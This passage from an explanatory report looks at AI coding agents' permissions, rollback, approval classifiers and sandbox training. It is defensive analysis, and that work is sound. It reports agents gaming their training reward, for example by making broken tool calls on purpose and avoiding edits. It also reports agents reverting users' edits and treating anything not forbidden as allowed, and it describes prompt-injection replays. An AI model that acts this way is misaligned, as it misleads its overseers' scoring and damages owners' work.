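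Sometimes none of these methods can establish whether it is safe to continue. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four sets of decision rules on 37 simulated cases. The rules could check, wait, retry, compensate or ask for help. Each set had a complete list of the ways the service might behave, far more than an owner normally has. All four finished 28 cases in a demonstrably safe way, handed six to a person and left three unresolved. In one case the action had succeeded, but no available evidence could prove it.

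The researchers then let two small language models choose the actions, with a program that blocked unsafe ones. Given only the evidence, the models proposed 399 actions, and the program blocked 317 of them. The models safely completed 9 of 58 runs, and 30 when a planning program also recommended the next step. Larger models might need less help, but a check outside the model is a small burden compared with a second payment.

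An agent that stops should leave enough information for someone else to finish the work. Zhu and colleagues recommend listing the exact requests, the effects known to have happened, those still in doubt, the work that remains and the actions still permitted. For a card payment that timed out, the shop owner would need the order number, the amount, the time of the request and its idempotency key. The owner can then ask the payment provider whether the charge went through before anyone resends the request.

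## Whether rollback justifies broader permissions

Most coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. An owner who can reverse mistakes afterwards may not need to approve every step in advance. That depends on how many mistakes the approvals prevent and how many a rollback can reverse.

### The case for fewer prompts

Permission prompts take time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

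Users also approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%, and its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports 93%. A high rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do object when they have something worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

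Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission prompt in which a clearly dangerous command had replaced the real one. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, so an owner might be more careful with a live shop. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

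*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Zhong and colleagues found that weak user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. Some reports had both problems.

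More approval prompts can reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds and is clicking "approve" by habit when a malicious request arrives.

Rollback doesn't depend on anyone reading a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* tells users that checkpoints let them pursue "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks" because they can "always return to a prior code state", though checkpoints don't cover changes made by Bash commands. Anthropic's classifier also skips edits inside the project folder because they "are reviewable via version control". When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, 34 of 175 responses (19%) mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes.

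### The expected loss from one action

The argument can be put as a formula. The expected loss from one action is

*p*[*rC* + (1 − *r*)*L*],

where *p* is the chance of a serious error, *r* is the share of errors that someone catches in time and can restore, *C* is the cost of a restore, and *L* is the loss from an error that nobody restores.

Suppose *p* is 0.001, *C* is $200 and *L* is $100,000. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. The last column gives the number of actions that the owner could allow, for each one allowed without rollback, before the total expected loss exceeded the original:

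| *r* | Expected loss per action | Actions for the same total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rollback) | $100 | 1 |
| 0.6 | $40.12 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | $10.18 | 10 |
| 0.99 | $1.20 | 83 |

With *r* at 0.99, doubling the cost of a restore lowers the last figure from 83 to 72. Doubling the share of errors that nobody undoes, from 1% to 2%, lowers it to 46. An owner who wants to give an agent more freedom should therefore focus more on reducing that share than on reducing the cost of restores.

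The formula also gives the value of a prompt. If a prompt takes ten seconds to read and the reader's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs about $0.17. If the reader catches 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the prompt prevents $13.60 of expected loss without rollback, $1.38 when *r* is 0.9, and $0.16 when *r* is 0.99, which is about what the prompt costs.

Without rollback, a classifier that blocks 89% of errors would lower the loss from $100 to $11, about as much as rollback alone would with *r* at 0.9. Using both would lower it to $1.12 if the errors the classifier misses are as easy to undo as the rest. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, which suggests a slightly lower catch rate in practice.

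Few owners know their own *r*. The 40% share of unrecoverable cases in Zhong and colleagues' reports would put *r* at no more than 0.6, but that sample is skewed towards disasters. Rehearsals give better evidence. An owner needs about 299 successful restores in a row to be reasonably confident of a success rate above 99%, because a true rate of only 99% would still produce such a run 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). For a rate above 90%, 29 are enough. Grigorev's nightly restore test would take about ten months to reach 299, and it tests only whether the backup works, not whether someone would notice a mistake in time.

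### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats errors as separate events, but an agent that misunderstands a rule may apply it wrongly in fifty tasks on the same night. The average loss is the same as for fifty unrelated errors, but a small shop may not survive fifty losses at once.

It also multiplies averages, which is misleading if the errors that can't be restored are the most expensive. Suppose the average loss is still $100,000 and *r* is still 0.99, but the 1% of errors that nobody can restore cost $1 million each. The expected loss per action is then

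0.001 × (0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $1,000,000) ≈ $10.20,

so the owner could allow about 10 times as many actions, not 83. This pattern is plausible, because some of the worst mistakes, such as the deletion at PocketOS, also remove the usual means of recovery.

Slow detection lowers *r* and raises *C*, as with the shop's emptied delivery addresses. Broader permissions can make this worse, because the agent does more while people watch less of what it does.

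Permissions can also change *p*. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's README without being asked.

Finally, *L* normally includes only the owner's losses. Suppose each error shows some customers' addresses to a stranger before anyone restores the data. An owner who allows 83 times as many actions has the same expected loss as before, but the customers face 83 times as many disclosures. They haven't agreed to this trade, and restoring the data doesn't undo the disclosures.

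### A replay of approval rules

If reversibility is a good basis for permissions, a rule based on it should stop more harmful actions or interrupt people less often. Waghmare and Sufi tested for both effects by replaying 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains office tasks, some with malicious instructions planted in the data, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

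The researchers applied several rules to the recorded actions and counted how often each would have required approval. Their session guard uses the Reversibility Classes and the agent's earlier actions. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the owner has approved the destination.

Planted instructions succeeded in 47 runs. In 29 of these, the researchers could identify the action responsible:

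| Rule | Harmful actions held for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with saved copies of some files | 29 | 1,903 |

The session guard covered every harmful action but didn't reduce requests. Both it and the read/write rule averaged about 1.6 per benign run. All 11 of the guard's additional catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can leak data by, for instance, putting a customer's name in the web address it visits. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, coverage fell back to 18.

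The last row is the most relevant to whether rollback can replace prompts. Saved copies made 15 file changes restorable, so those changes no longer needed a prompt. Only one was in a benign run, and the other 14 were in runs with planted instructions, so backups removed almost no interruptions from legitimate work. Backups might remove many more prompts for a coding agent, which edits files far more often than an agent that answers customers.

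An action held for approval can also still go ahead if someone approves it. If people refused only 13.6% of the 29 harmful requests, they would stop about four. The replay couldn't measure how many harmful actions approval would prevent, because nobody saw the requests and the recorded agents never had to respond to a refusal.

A stricter rule is to block actions that the agent can't reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that looks for a way to undo each proposed action, scores the action from 0 to 1, and blocks it if the score is below 0.8. One irreversible step reduces the score of a whole sequence to zero.

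Adding a program that blocks actions that can't be undone raised average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three τ²-bench domains (airline, retail and telecom). The largest gains came from weaker models on airline tasks, while the two strongest models did worse on both airline and retail tasks. For example, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail. Customers may legitimately want something that can't be undone, so blocking every such action also blocks legitimate work. The scores measure task completion, not how much harm the program prevented.

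### Whether safeguards make people less careful

Risk compensation is the idea that people act less carefully when they feel protected. The classic example is the long-disputed claim that drivers take more risks when they wear seat belts. A common objection is that people may become somewhat less careful and still keep most of the benefit of the protection.

Under the expected-loss formula, carelessness would have to raise *p* 83-fold to cancel the benefit of rollback when *r* is 0.99. But permissions can broaden as carelessness grows. If the owner allows 20 times as many actions and each is three times as likely to go wrong, the total expected loss is about 70% of the original when *r* is 0.99, and six times the original when *r* is 0.9.

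In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions were more likely to grant them in a controlled or isolated environment. Three of the 18 interviewees said they paid less attention there. Being less careful may be sensible in a disposable copy, where a mistake does less harm. It becomes dangerous when the copy protects less than developers think, or when they keep the habit after returning to live state. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

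Other answers suggest that rollback doesn't make people willing to grant every permission. One interviewee relied on backups and git to make mistakes recoverable but still preferred to delete files manually rather than let the agent do it. In the survey, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, which rollback can't make private again once it has been exposed.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested. These developers didn't use more safeguards to compensate. Risk compensation, where people take less care because they feel safe, could explain this pattern but doesn't easily explain another result. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents should have been more careful, but 70% of them often approved some type of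 action without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

Heavy users may both hear of more problems and tire of prompts, although the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers may also be watching the agent's work instead of reading each request. In an Anthropic study summarized in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and the rate rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Wu and colleagues note that the experienced users in that study also interrupted the agent more often.

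Neither survey compared people's behaviour with and without rollback, so the size of any compensation is unknown. A more immediate concern is that the actions most commonly approved without close review in Wu and colleagues' survey are among those that rollback covers worst. These were accessing the internet, outside services and connected tools, which 36% of respondents often approved this way.

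### Permission by tool, environment or reversibility

An owner can base permissions on the tool an agent uses, the environment where it works, or whether someone can reverse the effect:

| Basis | Example for the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Always allow `python` | A script can do almost anything |
| Environment | Allow everything on the database branch | Live credentials may reach beyond the branch |
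| Reversibility | Allow changes the harness can restore | Someone has to classify each effect correctly |

Permission by tool is the easiest kind to set up and often the broadest. Anthropic reports that 43% of active command-line users have rules that allow interpreters such as Python or Node, which in practice lets the agent run any command. Auto mode ignores these rules so that its classifier can check what the agent runs.

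Granting permissions by environment removes the most approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox with automatic approval limits what the agent can reach only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. An owner who checks the network rules and credentials once can then skip hundreds of prompts about individual commands.

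Permissions based on reversibility can also cover actions that reach outside the copy. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that agents act freely at R0, act and then report at R1, ask or stay within an agreed budget at R2, and ask every time at R3. At R4, the agent never acts without explicit authorization. For 61 of 481 tools, using the Model Context Protocol's own labels instead of the researchers' draft registry would change whether the agent has to ask. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command alone is "an insufficient justification for autonomy".

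Good categories don't help if people still approve the prompts without reading them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 participants wrote their own rules for consequences such as spending money, sending messages and deleting files. They set most rules to "ask". These rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or using an automated reviewer, and participants approved most of the overreach when the prompt appeared.

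All three approaches can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that whether a rule allows an action must depend on what the agent has already done. Reading the customer list may be acceptable, and so may sending a message to a supplier, but sending a message after reading the list could leak it. The session guard is a simple rule of this kind.

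For the shop, the approaches work best together. The refund agent can run any command on its own branch if it has no live credentials and can't reach other systems. The owner then reviews the finished change before it goes live, along with any emails the harness has held back. The owner makes one decision about a result instead of answering forty questions about commands, and people seem to examine results more carefully. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected code changes line by line were also less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without close review.

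For a long task, the owner can also review the work at a few checkpoints, so that an early mistake doesn't spoil the later work. Actions on live systems need tighter limits. The owner might let the agent refund up to £50 a day without asking, but require approval for anything above that and for any change to the live database. Despite its results with the classifier, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

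## Training in resettable sandboxes or on state that persists

Developers also use disposable copies to train agents. During training, an agent can delete a database without consequences, because the training system discards each copy after one attempt. Once deployed, it may work on a shop's live files while other people are editing them. Developers can narrow this gap by giving the deployed agent a fresh copy for every task, or by training it on state that persists or that others change.

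### One task, many attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training system adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, by running several separate attempts at each task from the same starting point and comparing their scores (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

Suppose a developer turns the shop's refund bug into a training task. The agent attempts it eight times, each time in a separate copy of the same code, packages and test orders. Three attempts pass the tests and score 1, and five fail and score 0. The average is 0.375, so each pass is 0.625 above it and each failure is 0.375 below it. The training system makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences, and then deletes all eight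 copies.

GRPO, a widely used method, also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. Cursor omits this step because it exaggerates small differences when every attempt succeeds. For example, four successful attempts might score 1.00 and the other four 0.99 because they took slightly longer. The differences from the average are ±0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing gives +1 and −1. The same step would give about +1.29 and −0.77 in the refund group. A trivial delay would therefore affect training almost as much as the difference between success and failure.

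### Why attempts need the same starting state

If the eight attempts shared one folder, the fourth might fix the bug, and training would then reward the fifth for passing without changing anything. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar fault in the company's own evaluations, where Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the git history from earlier trials.

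The machines also have to match. Anthropic varied the available memory up to five times the baseline on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose with memory, but by only 1.54 percentage points.

Even a perfect reset doesn't help if the starting state contains part of the answer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a project and Composer has to rebuild it. In one case, Composer worked out the definition of a deleted function from a leftover type-checking cache. In another, it reconstructed a third-party library's interface from compiled Java code.

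Separate copies also let the attempts run at the same time. At 20 minutes each, eight attempts in sequence take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Dong and colleagues say that a group typically has between tens and the low hundreds of attempts, and that slow copying then limits training speed. DeltaBox can start up to 64 attempts from one prepared process, at 0.55 to 5.1 ms each. E2B and CubeSandbox took 10 to 25 times as long to start a whole group. Some training methods also start new attempts from the middle of an earlier one, which avoids repeating the steps they share.

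The original environment has to be set up before a system can copy it. Cursor's *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* describes an agent that installs a project's packages and checks that the code runs. If this setup fails, the training attempts use computing power without producing a useful score.

### What the score leaves out

In the refund task, only the agent changes the sandbox. Nobody else edits `refunds.js` after the agent has read it, and no customer places an order during a migration. The agent therefore gains nothing by checking for newer changes before it overwrites a file.

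Damage that the tests don't cover doesn't lower the score either. Suppose an agent fixes the bug carefully in one attempt, and in another empties the invoices table to get past an error before making the same fix. If the tests cover only refunds, both attempts score 1.

Care can even lower the score. To make Composer answer easy requests quickly, Cursor penalizes long attempts:

*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)],

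where *x* combines the amount of text and the number of tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, one more unit of effort costs 0.47 when *x* is 3 but only 0.10 when *x* is 99. Looking through a folder before deleting it would therefore cost most in a short task, and the tests may offer no reward in return. Developers can reward careful behaviour separately. Cursor already penalizes some poor uses of tools, but someone has to think of each behaviour first.

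Training sandboxes also restrict access to outside services, because a reset can't undo a payment. Cursor sends all internet traffic from its sandboxes through a filtering proxy. Ang and colleagues suggest approximating outside services by replaying recorded responses or by using a world model, which predicts how a service would respond. Replay can't handle new requests, and the world model's predictions can be wrong. If the simulated payment provider never loses a reply, the agent gets no practice handling timeouts.

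### Giving the deployed agent a fresh copy

Several developers make deployment resemble training by running both on the same system. For an early version of Composer, Cursor adapted the infrastructure behind its cloud agents to run hundreds of thousands of training sandboxes at once. Robinson (2025) also describes this shared system in *Building Cursor Composer* and notes that demand from training comes in sharper bursts.

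Cursor trained Composer 2 on Anyrun, the platform that runs its customers' cloud agents. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with a full development environment, including a browser. One cluster can start more than 500 sandboxes a second. Cursor also runs a second copy of its product's backend for training, so that tools such as code search work as they do for customers. Cursor deliberately keeps a few differences, such as stricter checks on how Composer calls a tool.

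Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, similarly trained its SWE-1.5 model on the virtual machine system that runs Devin, partly to keep training aligned with production (Teo, Jha and colleagues, *Introducing SWE-1.5*). According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), each of the company's cloud agents started in its own container, with the user's code and no internet access. OpenAI later let users allow access to chosen sites, for example so that an agent could install missing packages.

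Some evidence suggests that a close match helps. SWE-1.5 scored noticeably better in the harness it trained with than in others, partly because more of its tool calls failed elsewhere. This comparison shows the value of familiar tools, but it doesn't test the effect of a fresh copy. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for the model it started from. Cursor had also trained it on a large amount of additional code and ran the benchmark on Anyrun, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the model works on files that other people are changing.

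A deployed agent that works in a fresh copy has the same conditions it trained in, but its work still has to reach live state. Training normally scores the finished copy, before anyone merges the change or sends the emails it produces. The agent gets no practice in adapting its work to a main branch that has changed since the copy was made, so a person or another program has to handle that step.

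Some products are also moving away from fresh copies. According to Cognition, Devin can now repeat a task on a schedule and keep its state between runs. If Monday's run leaves a broken configuration file, Tuesday's run starts with it. Devin can also divide a large task among several agents, each still with its own virtual machine.

### Adding another writer to the sandbox

Developers can also change the training. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. To address this, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while GPT-5.2-Codex worked on its training tasks, and rewarded the model if it didn't revert them (*Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, 2025).

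In the refund task, the simulated user might change the wording of an error message in `refunds.js` while the agent is editing the same file. An agent that runs `git reset --hard` to start over erases the user's wording and loses the reward.

OpenAI then tested whether its models preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
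| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |

The scores rose, but the models differ in many ways, and the latest increase is only 0.01. To isolate the effect of the simulated user, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without it. If the score is the share of test cases passed, GPT-5.2-Codex still failed about one in four.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for the next model. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program so that the model asks the user about conflicting edits before continuing. This is sensible because keeping every edit isn't always right. If the user accidentally deletes a bracket, for example, the agent shouldn't build around the error just to avoid reverting it.

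The simulated user works inside an ordinary resettable sandbox, so training on shared state doesn't require live state. However, the simulated user makes comparisons between attempts less exact. If one attempt edits `refunds.js` after two minutes and another after ten, the same conflicting user edit at minute five comes after the first attempt's edit but before the second's. Some of the difference in their scores will come from that timing.

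### Training on live users' work

Cursor trains its Composer model on customers' real sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Their system collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current model and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, checks it against benchmarks and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours.

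In a comparison with users of Composer 1.5, the new training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the project. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. The improvement suggests that Composer still had something to learn after simulated training, though the same amount of extra sandbox training might also have helped.

Whether an edit stays in a project is a useful measure because it depends on what happens after other people continue the work. But it is noisy, since a user may keep a bad edit without noticing the fault or remove a good one because the plan has changed. Users normally react to only one attempt, so Cursor can't compare eight attempts from the same state as it does in a sandbox. Jackson and colleagues say the method needs large batches of data to make progress.

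A model trained on real users' sessions can still exploit gaps in the score. Cursor initially discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task and thereby avoid the penalty. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

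Jackson and colleagues argue that users make such behaviour harder to hide, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. That is plausible for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. When the shop's agent emptied the delivery addresses, nobody noticed for an hour and a half, so the damage might never have affected the score. Any harmful behaviour that the benchmarks miss reaches users in the next release.

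### Keeping state from one task to the next

A simulated shop could also persist through several tasks. Suppose the agent fixes refunds on Monday, adds loyalty tiers on Tuesday and runs a migration on Wednesday. If it takes a careless shortcut on Monday and leaves bad data behind, its own migration may fail on Wednesday.

This means the number of attempts needed for a fair comparison multiplies each day. Eight attempts at Monday's task leave the shop in eight different states. Making eight attempts from each of those states takes 64 attempts on Tuesday and 512 on Wednesday. Developers could run eight separate weeks instead, but then Wednesday's attempts would start from different states, and a low score might reflect the agent's work on Wednesday or a mistake it made on Monday.

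Cursor already has this difficulty within single attempts, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools and records how this changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model towards those probabilities without the reminder. A similar hint could correct Monday's shortcut, but someone would first have to trace Wednesday's failure back to it.

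Persistent state also rules out methods that depend on exact repetition. *State2State* (2026) describes one that creates training tasks without people writing them. An agent explores an environment, and the system records the states it reaches. The system later gives the agent a starting state and a recorded state as the target, then checks whether what the agent can observe at the end matches the target. This works only where the system can reproduce states by setting them up again or replaying the steps. If the target is a refunded order with 12 mugs in stock and a customer buys a mug before the check, the comparison fails even though the agent refunded the order.

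Snapshots could restore some repeatability. Ang and colleagues suggest using branches to keep intermediate states during training and collect rewards over time, but they report no training results. With these branches, a developer could return to the shop as it was on Tuesday evening and run eight attempts from there.

| Agents train on | Other writers | Equal starts | What mistakes can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
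| A sandbox reset after each task | None | Yes | One copy |
| The same, with a simulated user | Simulated | Yes, though edits may come at different stages | One copy |
| A sandbox kept between tasks | Optional | Only from a snapshot | Later tasks |
| Live users' work | Real | No | Users' projects |

Adding simulated writers to a resettable sandbox looks like the best starting point, because it supplies part of what the sandbox lacks and keeps mistakes inside the copy. Live work is more useful for finding what the simulation leaves out. But a sandbox contains mistakes only if someone has isolated it correctly. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed misconfigured tests in which agents acted on real organisations' systems.

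### Whether habits carry over to live systems

An agent trained only on disposable state might treat live state as disposable too. This is plausible because training gives the agent little reason to protect anything the score doesn't cover, but the evidence is indirect.

OpenAI's observation about user edits fits this explanation, but an agent might also revert an unfamiliar change because it mistakes the change for its own error. That could happen after any kind of training, and OpenAI didn't trace the behaviour to resets.

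More recent figures have the same weakness. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal simulations, the rate of destructive behaviour was 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. According to the quoted passages, Sol tended to treat anything the user hadn't clearly prohibited as allowed. That tendency does little harm in a sandbox and could do a lot in a live shop, but the figures don't show where Sol acquired it.

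The deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club can't settle the question either. An overly broad token made the first possible and an outdated state file led to the second, so both can be explained without reference to training.

There is better evidence that, more generally, models pick up habits from gaps in their scoring. Composer's deliberately broken calls are one example. While training Composer 2, Cursor also saw the model leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments or stop using any tool except the terminal, and it added rewards to correct this. These cases make it more likely that unscored damage leads to careless habits, but they do not show how often it does.

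A direct test would train two versions of one model on the same tasks. One would work alone in its sandboxes, while the other would share them with simulated colleagues and lose points for damaging their work. Researchers would then compare the two on new projects where other people's changes appear without warning. None of the results above comes from such a test.

An owner can test for the habit without knowing its cause. The owner forks the shop and gives the agent an ordinary task. Halfway through, a script edits one of the agent's files and adds an order, and a program later checks whether both changes are still there. As with rehearsed restores, a few successes prove little. The owner needs 59 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the agent destroys other people's work less than 5% of the time. Each run has its own copy, so all 59 can start at once.
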